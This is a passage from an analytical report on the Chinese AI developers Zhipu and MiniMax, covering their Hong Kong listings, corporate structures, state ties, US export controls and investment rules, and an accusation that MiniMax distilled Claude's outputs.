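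The CSRC's rules also forbid comments in listing documents that misrepresent or disparage China's laws and policies, business environment or courts. This may explain some of MiniMax's vague wording. It discusses its China risks under a heading about "the geographic markets in which we operate", and describes a ban on content that "impairs the national dignity of certain countries". It warns that governments "in certain markets" use licensing, limits on foreign ownership and favourable treatment of domestic companies. China does all three, but the passage does not name it. Mild language about Chinese policy is therefore weak evidence that a company considers the political risk small.

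Separate confidentiality rules took effect on the same day. They require companies that list abroad, and the banks and other firms that advise them, to protect state secrets and official archives. The rules give Zhipu another reason to be vague about its public-sector customers, though many companies withhold customers' names for ordinary commercial reasons.

### A Beijing company and a Cayman company

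Zhipu is a joint stock company established in mainland China. Investors who buy its H shares, which are Hong Kong-traded shares in a mainland company, own part of the Beijing company itself.

MiniMax's shareholders own a company in the Cayman Islands, which owns subsidiaries in Shanghai, Beijing, Singapore and Hong Kong. MiniMax's annual report lists its registered office at Ugland House on Grand Cayman and its headquarters in Shanghai's Xuhui district. Cayman companies can easily issue several classes of shares, which suits a business with foreign venture investors and founders who want extra votes.

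The disadvantage is that money has to pass through China's currency controls. If the Cayman company lends to a mainland subsidiary, the loan must stay within a legal limit, and the subsidiary must register it with the foreign exchange authority. The Cayman company can put in capital instead, but this must also be registered, and the subsidiary may spend the money only within its approved line of business.

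Different limits apply to money leaving the mainland subsidiaries. They can pay dividends only from accumulated profits, and must first set aside at least 10% of each year's after-tax profit until the reserve reaches half of their registered capital. Shareholders who live in mainland China must also register their overseas holdings, and the authorities can block payments from the subsidiaries if they don't. The dividend limits matter little while MiniMax is losing money. It is more affected by the limits on bringing money in, because it raises capital in Hong Kong and develops its models through companies in Shanghai and Beijing.

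One of MiniMax's currency warnings states that "most of our revenue and costs are denominated in Renminbi", but more than 70% of its 2025 revenue came from outside China. Its lawyers may have adapted the sentence from another company's filing. It would have been more accurate for Zhipu, which earned about 90% of its revenue in mainland China in the first half of 2025, assuming its cloud customers were mostly Chinese.

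MiniMax can also count as a foreign investor in China because its parent is a Cayman company. Under rules in force since January 2021, China's planning agency and commerce ministry review foreign investments that could affect national security, including those that give a foreign investor control of important information technology. MiniMax warns that this review could delay or prevent its purchases of other Chinese companies.

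The same legal boundaries may protect MiniMax from some creditors. The company tells investors that China has no treaties with most countries for enforcing each other's court judgments, and that mainland courts can refuse to enforce a foreign judgment that conflicts with the public interest. If the Hollywood studios win their case, they may collect more easily from MiniMax's companies in Singapore than from those in Shanghai.

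ChinaTalk asks why MiniMax, which already had those Singapore companies, did not move from China to Singapore as the AI agent developer Manus did. Moving might not have freed MiniMax from Beijing's control. On 8 January 2026, the day Zhipu listed, China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and overseas investment.

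### The licences in the founder's companies

Some Chinese websites and apps need an internet content licence, and foreigners generally cannot own more than 50% of a company that holds one. This is a problem for a Cayman company that wants to run Xingye and Hailuo AI in China.

MiniMax first used a common workaround. Its chief executive, Yan Junjie, and an employee, Pan Lin, legally owned Shanghai MiniMax, which held the licence. A MiniMax subsidiary controlled that company through contracts. Investors in such a structure depend on the courts to uphold the contracts and on the legal owners to honour them.

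MiniMax replaced this arrangement before the listing:

1. In April 2025 Yan and Pan set up a new company, Shanghai Jizhi Wujie, in which Yan holds 99%. It has a wholly owned subsidiary.
2. In May a MiniMax subsidiary bought all of Shanghai MiniMax for RMB9.9 million.
3. In June the parties ended the old contracts. Yan's two new companies bought the web addresses xingyeai.com and hailuoai.com, together with two software copyrights, for RMB4.36 million, and took over the licences.

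MiniMax's shareholders now own Shanghai MiniMax outright, which is safer than controlling it by contract. But the licences for two of the company's best-known products in China belong to businesses that Yan almost entirely owns, and those businesses are outside the listed group. They also upload content, handle routine maintenance and promote the apps, while MiniMax develops the technology.

MiniMax says it could buy similar services elsewhere and that the two web addresses are not "fundamental or irreplaceable". That is plausible for maintenance and promotion, but replacing a licence holder might take longer, and users would have to find the new address. A serious dispute with Yan would therefore threaten MiniMax's Chinese consumer business as well as its research, though most of the company's revenue comes from abroad.

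### How much Zhipu sells to the state

Zhipu's work for public bodies includes models that help cities monitor bus traffic and estimate arrival times. According to ChinaTalk, telecommunications companies supplied 13.6% of Zhipu's on-premise revenue in the first six months of 2025, and other public-sector customers supplied 29.4%. ChinaTalk mistakenly gives the period as the first nine months.

| First half of 2025 | Revenue (RMB million) | Share of total revenue |
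|---|---|---|
| On-premise, telecommunications | 22.0 | 11.5% |
| On-premise, other public sector | 47.6 | 24.9% |
| On-premise, all other customers | 92.2 | 48.3% |
| Cloud | 29.1 | 15.2% |

The first two rows add up to about 36% of revenue, a rough measure of the state's share. State-owned companies dominate Chinese telecommunications but may not account for all of Zhipu's sales in that industry. The estimate also leaves out public bodies that used the cloud service, and may leave out state-owned companies in other industries, such as banking.

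The share for a full year could also be higher, because Chinese public bodies often complete purchases towards the end of the budget year. Zhipu records on-premise revenue when the customer accepts the finished system, and in 2024 only about 10% of that revenue came in the first half.

ChinaTalk identifies Zhipu's second-largest customer of 2025 as "almost certainly" the Ningxia branch of China Telecom. Zhipu describes the customer only as a telecommunications operator with registered capital of RMB213.1 billion and listings in Shanghai and Hong Kong. China Telecom's state-owned parent has that registered capital, and its main subsidiary has those listings, so the customer is very probably China Telecom. Neither detail is specific to Ningxia, a region in north-west China, so the branch is less certain.

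Zhipu's largest customer accounted for 11% of revenue in the half-year and the top five together for 40%, so the second-largest must have accounted for between 7.25% and 11%, or about RMB14 million to RMB21 million. If that customer was China Telecom and bought on-premise systems, it alone provided more than 60% of Zhipu's on-premise telecommunications revenue. Zhipu would then have had one important telecommunications contract rather than wide demand across the industry.

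Some public-sector customers may also be foreign. Zhipu says it is "building national and municipal foundation model platforms" in Southeast Asia, for governments that want AI systems under their own control. Its on-premise revenue from Malaysia and Singapore rose from RMB1.1 million in all of 2024 to RMB17.9 million in the first half of 2025. If Zhipu counted all of the 2025 amount as public-sector revenue, that would be more than a third of the RMB47.6 million in the table. These projects reduce Zhipu's dependence on Chinese budgets, but a foreign government may hesitate to build a national system with a company so close to the Chinese state.

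Zhipu presents its work for public services as evidence that its models suit many industries. The twelve major risks in its summary include Chinese regulation but not dependence on public buyers. A single change in government AI policy could affect both the rules Zhipu must follow and its customers' budgets.

The question mattered less by the first half of 2026, because Zhipu had moved most of its sales online and on-premise systems brought in at most 13.5% of revenue. Public bodies may also use the online service, but their on-premise contracts can no longer account for a third of revenue.

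### Small grants and larger investments

ChinaTalk calls Zhipu "a state-fund darling" and says MiniMax has courted less government money. The description fits Zhipu's shareholder list better than its grant income. Companies usually record government grants under "other income", and Zhipu's total other income was RMB19.3 million in 2024. Even if all of that came from grants, it would have covered less than 1% of that year's research spending. In the first half of 2025, other income was only RMB4.6 million.

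State-owned investors supplied much larger sums. In March 2025 alone, investors owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu announced investments of at least RMB1.8 billion in Zhipu. That is more than a fifth of the RMB8.36 billion Zhipu says it raised in eight rounds before the listing. A city that invests in an AI company usually hopes for jobs, local offices and tax revenue as well as a profit, and may also become a customer. These ties can help Zhipu win contracts, but they make it harder to tell how much of the demand would exist without the investment.

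MiniMax also has state-linked shareholders, though their stakes are small. Before the offering, they included funds connected with the insurer China Life, the state broadcaster China Media Group and Shanghai's state investment company. Subsidiaries of CICC, the state-controlled investment bank that helped sponsor the listing, managed two more funds. Together these funds held less than 0.6% of the votes and about 2.1% of the shares, compared with Alibaba's 13.7% of the shares.

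MiniMax describes the possible loss of one form of state support, a reduced tax rate, as a risk. Some of its mainland subsidiaries qualify as high-technology enterprises and pay 15% income tax instead of 25%. The lower rate is worth little to a subsidiary with no taxable profit, but would be valuable if MiniMax's research became profitable.

### Returning to mainland investors

In 2026 both companies prepared to sell shares in mainland China. According to Bamboo Works' *Listed less than half a year, Knowledge Atlas seeks A-share return*, Zhipu plans to list on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies. It wants to issue up to 38.8 million shares, about 8% of its enlarged capital, and raise up to RMB15 billion.

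If Zhipu sold all of those shares and raised the full amount, the average price would be about RMB387. Investors in Hong Kong paid HK$116.20, or roughly RMB105, in January. Bamboo Works links the plan to the steep rise in Zhipu's Hong Kong shares and to how quickly Chinese AI companies use up their capital. Zhipu would receive renminbi in China, where it buys most of its computing power, so it would not need to convert the money or bring it across the border.

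The sale would also reduce the founders' combined holding from roughly 30% to under 28%, if nothing else changed. It would give the Chinese authorities a larger part in Zhipu's fundraising, because the Shanghai exchange examines applications for a STAR listing and the CSRC decides whether to register the offering. For a Hong Kong listing, a company files with the CSRC, but the Hong Kong exchange examines the application.

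MiniMax's *Proposed Revision of Existing Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026), a circular to shareholders dated 26 August, still describes the company on its cover as a Cayman company controlled through weighted voting rights. Neither feature rules out a STAR listing. The chip maker SMIC listed there in 2020 as a Cayman company, and the board accepts weighted voting rights under certain conditions. MiniMax could therefore raise money from mainland investors without giving up its Cayman parent or Yan's control.

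The rules for AI developers also became stricter around the time of the Hong Kong listings. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026, in the week when the public could apply for shares. They raised the maximum fine for the most serious breaches to RMB10 million and added AI to the law for the first time, promising support for research and closer monitoring of risks.

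## United States export controls and investment limits

US rules also restrict Zhipu and MiniMax. The United States controls exports of the advanced chips that developers use to train large models, and since January 2025 it has restricted American investment in Chinese AI. Zhipu faces the stricter version of both sets of rules because the US government has blacklisted it. MiniMax is not on the blacklist, but it rents computing power from suppliers that need the controlled chips.

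### The case against Zhipu

On 16 January 2025, four days before President Biden left office, the US Commerce Department added Zhipu and nine of its subsidiaries to the Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to send American technology to anyone on this list. The Federal Register notice (2025) says the ten companies were added because they "advance the People's Republic of China's military modernization" by developing and integrating advanced AI research.

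The notice names no weapon, contract or military customer. It didn't have to, because officials need only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that an organisation's activities harm, or might harm, American security or foreign policy. A committee from several government departments can add an organisation by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, so a single department could keep Zhipu on the list.

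Cash reported the company's objection for Reuters in *Chinese AI-related firm Zhipu says strongly opposes inclusion*. Zhipu said the decision "lacked factual basis" and would not substantially affect its business, according to the South African technology site TechCentral. Geopolitechs adds the company's reason: it has its own core technology for large models. That reason is stronger for software than for hardware, because a company can design its own model and still need someone else's chips to train it. Neither side published evidence that would let an outsider judge the military accusation.

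The licence requirement covers every item subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the main American rules on exports. Those items include American goods anywhere in the world and many foreign products that contain American parts or depend on American technology. Nvidia's AI chips are covered even though a Taiwanese company manufactures them. The rules generally don't cover software that anyone can download. Officials apply a "presumption of denial" when they review applications to supply Zhipu, so sellers should expect a refusal.

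Being on the US Entity List does not freeze Zhipu's money or forbid Americans to buy from it. Zhipu earned all of its small on-premise revenue from the United States in the first half of 2025, which began only two weeks before it was added to the list.

### Zhipu's assessment of the damage

In the summary of its draft filing, Zhipu says that the listing has had no material adverse effect and will not have one in the near future, because the company "did not rely on any EAR item" from 2022 to mid-2025. Its directors assume that the United States will not widen the restrictions or the range of companies they cover.

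Zhipu's own research casts doubt on the stated reason. Researchers from Tsinghua and Zhipu reported that they trained GLM-130B, the model Zhipu cites as its example of pre-training, on 96 Nvidia servers with eight A100 chips each in mid-2022, which is within the period the statement covers.

Zhipu may have been distinguishing between owning a chip and using one. American rules have long treated shipping a chip as an export, but not ordinarily renting out computing time on it. A company that rents Nvidia chips can therefore say it received no controlled item. However, ChinaTalk found that some of Zhipu's largest purchases in 2022 and 2023 were of computing hardware. That hardware may have been Chinese, or Zhipu may have meant only that it could have managed without American products.

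By 2025 all five of Zhipu's largest suppliers were cloud computing providers, and every cloud supplier it disclosed was Chinese. The largest supplier accounted for 13.4% of purchases in the first half of the year, and the top five for 50.2%. Having several suppliers protects Zhipu if one fails or raises its prices, but it offers much less protection against a new American chip rule, which would affect all the Chinese providers at once.

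In its summary, Zhipu lists dependence on outside computing among its twelve major risks and mentions possible disruption and price changes. Ten pages later, it discusses the Entity List separately and says it has no material effect. Investors had to connect the two passages to see that export controls could cause the disruption.

### Chinese chips

Zhipu's best evidence that it can cope with being on the US Entity List came after the prospectus. Its August 2026 *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* says that the company runs models on more than 100,000 Chinese chips and that its cost per token has fallen by 80% since the start of the year. GLM-5.3-Flash was the first model it served under very heavy traffic entirely on Chinese hardware.

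The main technical obstacle was memory. To produce each new token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters and a stored record of the text so far. If its memory is small or slow, the chip is idle much of the time, and long documents make this worse. Zhipu's engineers rewrote the software to reduce transfers from memory by doing extra calculations. They also had some chips process the user's text while others generated the answer. The company says these changes tripled performance on the same hardware and made coding work cost about the same as on imported chips.

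These results concern running a finished model. Training is harder to move to new hardware because thousands of chips must exchange data continually for weeks, and one fault can interrupt them all. Zhipu said it trained GLM-Image, an image generator it released in January 2026, entirely on Huawei chips. But GLM-Image is much smaller than Zhipu's flagship language models, and the August announcement doesn't identify the chips used to train those.

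Zhipu's revenue rose fivefold in a year despite the US blacklist. But in early 2026 it had more demand than computing power, and better access to Nvidia chips might have let it sell more. Zhipu attributes the shortage to worldwide supply limits, but it is not possible to tell from its accounts how much was due to those limits and how much to the blacklist.

### What MiniMax means by "direct"

MiniMax reports that it has not been subject to sanctions, and that its legal adviser on sanctions found that it complied with American export rules in all material respects. It owns no training clusters. ChinaTalk reports that the company calls this a "light-asset" strategy, and that its cloud suppliers have included five Chinese firms, two in Singapore, and one incorporated in both countries.

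In its risk factors, MiniMax says it developed its products "without direct using material U.S. software or technology". It adds that it could generally replace the American service providers that support its international business, and concludes that its research does not materially rely on American technology. In the next paragraph, it warns that export controls could prevent its suppliers in China from obtaining hardware, which could materially affect its operations.

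The two statements are compatible only if "direct" excludes the chips MiniMax rents, and its research papers suggest that the rented chips were largely American. The January 2025 paper on the MiniMax-01 models describes a training cluster of 1,500 to 2,500 Nvidia H800 chips. MiniMax also reports using 512 H800s for three weeks in the last stage of training M1. The 75% efficiency figure MiniMax gave investors matches a measurement in the MiniMax-01 paper, made on Nvidia's H20.

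Nvidia designed the H800 and H20 for China to stay within earlier American limits. The United States stopped sales of the H800 in October 2023 and began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025. MiniMax cites the H20 decision in its risk factors as an example of American policy, but does not say there that it had run its own models on that chip. Its warning about suppliers therefore describes its position more accurately than its claim of independence.

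When Washington allows a chip to be sold in China, MiniMax's suppliers may be able to buy it, but Zhipu's own applications still face a presumption of denial. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing exports of Nvidia's more powerful H200 to China case by case. MiniMax had warned only of tighter rules, which is normal in a list of risks.

### The end of easy renting abroad

Chinese developers could also rent advanced chips in countries where Nvidia could still sell them freely. In November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to close this route with a new rule. Its export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The law firm Wiley Rein's summary,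 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), calls the rule "long-awaited".

The rule took effect on 19 November. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips that will go into data centres providing "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. The rule therefore covers MiniMax, which has its headquarters in Shanghai, despite its Cayman parent and Singapore subsidiaries.

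A second part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers might pass them on to China. Qualifying American-owned buyers are exempt from this part. MiniMax's suppliers in Singapore may therefore find it harder to expand, even if most of their customers have no connection to China. The rule could also hurt Zhipu's projects in Malaysia and Singapore if customers there planned to run GLM models on new Nvidia chips.

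MiniMax warned in its prospectus about tighter chip controls, specifically their effect on "our technology vendors in China", but the November rule affects vendors outside China. Its more general warning about broader restrictions from other countries would cover almost any new rule. The effect on MiniMax depends mainly on how much of its computing power it rents outside China.

### Companies that a blacklisted company owns

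The Entity List applies to the organisations it names, so a blacklisted company could once keep buying American technology through an unlisted subsidiary. To prevent this, the Commerce Department issued a rule in September 2025 that extends the restrictions to any company in which blacklisted organisations own at least 50%, directly or indirectly. Their stakes are added together, so a company with two blacklisted shareholders holding 30% and 20% would be covered.

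MiniMax told investors that the United States had delayed this rule until at least November 2026. Just before the delay ran out, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it to 10 January 2027, so the rule was still not in force in early December 2026.

China granted a similar extension at the same time. In April 2025 it had banned exports of goods with possible military uses to 16 American organisations, and it later suspended the ban. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension by two months. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) links this extension to an agreement in trade talks. The matching dates suggest that the American delay is part of the same agreement. If so, whether the rule returns will depend more on tariffs and minerals than on Zhipu's conduct.

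Zhipu is more exposed to the rule than MiniMax. Any majority-owned Zhipu subsidiary not among the nine named in 2025 would automatically come under the restrictions. Less than six weeks after the first suspension began, Zhipu's directors published an assurance that assumed the range of restricted companies would not widen. MiniMax has no single shareholder near 50%, so the rule would be more likely to affect it through a cloud supplier with a blacklisted owner.

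### When an American investor must report or refuse

The US Treasury's outbound investment rule, which took effect on 2 January 2025, restricts what Americans may finance. It covers share purchases, some loans, joint ventures and certain investments through foreign funds. The rule bans "prohibited" investments and requires American investors to report "notifiable" ones to the Treasury within 30 days of completing them. For investments in AI developers, the category depends on what the AI system is for and how much computation was used to train it.

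| | Notifiable | Prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | More than 10²³ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations, or more than 10²⁴ if the data are mainly biological sequences |
| Military, government intelligence or mass surveillance use | The system is designed for such a use but does not meet the stricter test | The system is designed exclusively for such a use, or the developer intends it for one |
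| Other uses | Cybersecurity, digital forensics, testing computer defences, or controlling robots | None |
| Developer's status | No additional test | The developer is on the Entity List and does anything in either column |

MiniMax says American purchases of its equity are likely to be notifiable but not prohibited, because of the computing power it uses and the purposes of its systems. It gives no figures, but readers can roughly check the claim against its published research.

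The usual estimate of training computation is 6 × active parameters × training tokens. Processing a token takes about two operations for each active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For a mixture-of-experts model, the estimate includes only the parameters used to process each token.

The largest language model in the MiniMax-01 paper has 45.9 billion active parameters, and MiniMax trained it on about 11.4 trillion tokens:

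6 × 45.9 billion × 11.4 trillion ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁴ operations

This is about 31 times the notification threshold and just under a third of the prohibition threshold, so MiniMax's assessment was correct for this model. Counting all 456 billion parameters would wrongly give 3.1 × 10²⁵, well over the prohibition threshold.

The table applies the same estimate to other models from the two companies. MiniMax built M1 by training MiniMax-01 on another 7.5 trillion tokens, so M1's row includes both stages. For GLM-5.3-Flash, the estimate assumes one pass through its 30-trillion-token training dataset.

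| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of the 10²⁵ limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-130B (2022) | 130 billion | 0.4 trillion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 3% |
| MiniMax-01 (2025) | 45.9 billion | 11.4 trillion | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 31% |
| MiniMax-M1 (2025) | 45.9 billion | 18.9 trillion | 5.2 × 10²⁴ | 52% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (2026) | 18 billion | 30 trillion | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | 32% |

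The true totals are higher than these estimates, which leave out the computation for reinforcement learning, now used heavily by both companies, and the extra computation for comparing tokens in very long texts. MiniMax is still well below the limit because its designs need less computation. M2 has only about 10 billion active parameters and would need about 167 trillion tokens to reach the limit.

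MiniMax could still easily cross the limit. An H800 working at 40% of its theoretical speed performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 10²⁵ operations would take about seven million chip-hours. MiniMax's figures for M1 imply a rental price of about US$2 per chip-hour, so the total cost would be about US$14 million, less than 5% of what the company spent on research in the first half of 2026. MiniMax warned investors that changes in its technology could bring it under the prohibition. This is one of its more realistic warnings, because most of its new capital is going to computing and research.

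The Treasury could also change the rule. The Trump administration said in February 2025 that it would consider extending the restrictions to publicly traded securities, as MiniMax notes. That December, Congress wrote the programme into law and told the Treasury to write new regulations, so the present thresholds may change.

### Why Zhipu turned American investors away

Zhipu's prospectus excludes American investors from the offering, even if they buy outside the United States. This is probably because Zhipu is on the Entity List, so investments that would normally only require notification are prohibited, as the last row of the table of thresholds shows. GLM-130B had already passed the notification threshold in 2022, and Zhipu has since trained much larger models.

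The rule exempts publicly traded securities, but it is less clear whether this covers shares that investors agree to buy before trading begins. MiniMax said only that its shares "may be" exempt and advised buyers to consult their lawyers, noting that there was no published precedent for how the Treasury would apply the rule. An American who wrongly assumed the exemption applied might fail to file a required report when buying MiniMax shares, but buying Zhipu shares could be illegal and bring a fine of up to twice the value of the investment. Because of that risk, Zhipu and its bank had good reason to avoid the question.

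The blacklist kept Americans from buying Zhipu's shares in the offering. Once trading began, the exception generally allowed them to buy shares from other investors on the exchange, provided they gained no special rights.

Zhipu has also continued to raise money elsewhere. In July 2026 it arranged to sell up to 19.78 million new shares to at least six professional, institutional or other investors, according to Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026). Zhipu had already raised large sums from Chinese cities without American funds.

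MiniMax left more room for American investors. The draft mentions that some participants, whose description it redacts, had said they intended to notify the Treasury. This suggests that the rule had a practical effect on MiniMax's fundraising as well as being a standard warning. MiniMax did not depend on American investors either. ChinaTalk reports that its biggest dollar investor in the offering was the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, with US$65 million.

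### Accusations of copying

In February 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, accused MiniMax and two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, of using fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. MiniMax had not clearly anticipated such an accusation in its risk factors. Training one model on another's answers is called distillation, and it is common and often legitimate, for example when a company trains a small model on the answers of its own larger one. But Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude's answers to build competing models, and the company does not offer Claude in China.

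Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of about 16 million exchanges to MiniMax and said they focused on coding and tool use. It also said that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic did not name Zhipu. MiniMax did not immediately respond to reporters' requests for comment.

Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses and other technical records, but it did not publish enough of these for outsiders to check the claim. It also competes with MiniMax and supports stricter chip controls, so it had an interest in the conclusion. But it could see the traffic on its own service, which outsiders could not.

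Even if the accusation is true, distillation would explain only part of MiniMax's progress. If each exchange produced 1,000 tokens, 13 million exchanges would yield 13 billion tokens, or about 0.1% of the training data for MiniMax-01. That is too little to replace pre-training, but it could be valuable later in training, when a developer teaches a model to work as an agent and good examples are scarce. Agent work was also the fastest-growing part of MiniMax's business in 2026.

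MiniMax's prospectus warns that its training data may include trade secrets or material collected from websites in breach of their terms of service, which could lead to intellectual property lawsuits. This is the closest it comes to discussing the copying of rival models' answers. It does not mention that practice, or the possibility that the US government might treat it as a security problem. Its most specific warning about the Entity List is that one of its business partners, rather than MiniMax itself, might be added.

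The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in Congress in June 2025, would generally bar federal agencies from using AI from China and several other countries. MiniMax warned investors about the broader risk of "protectionist or national security policies" that restrict trade in technology, but not about this particular kind of ban.

The direct loss from such a law would probably be small, because few of either company's customers are American agencies. A wider ban covering government contractors or private companies would matter more, particularly to MiniMax, which earns most of its revenue outside China. Officials can block payments to MiniMax but can't easily find every downloaded copy of its open models, so the company would lose its paying American customers while many other Americans kept using its models for free.
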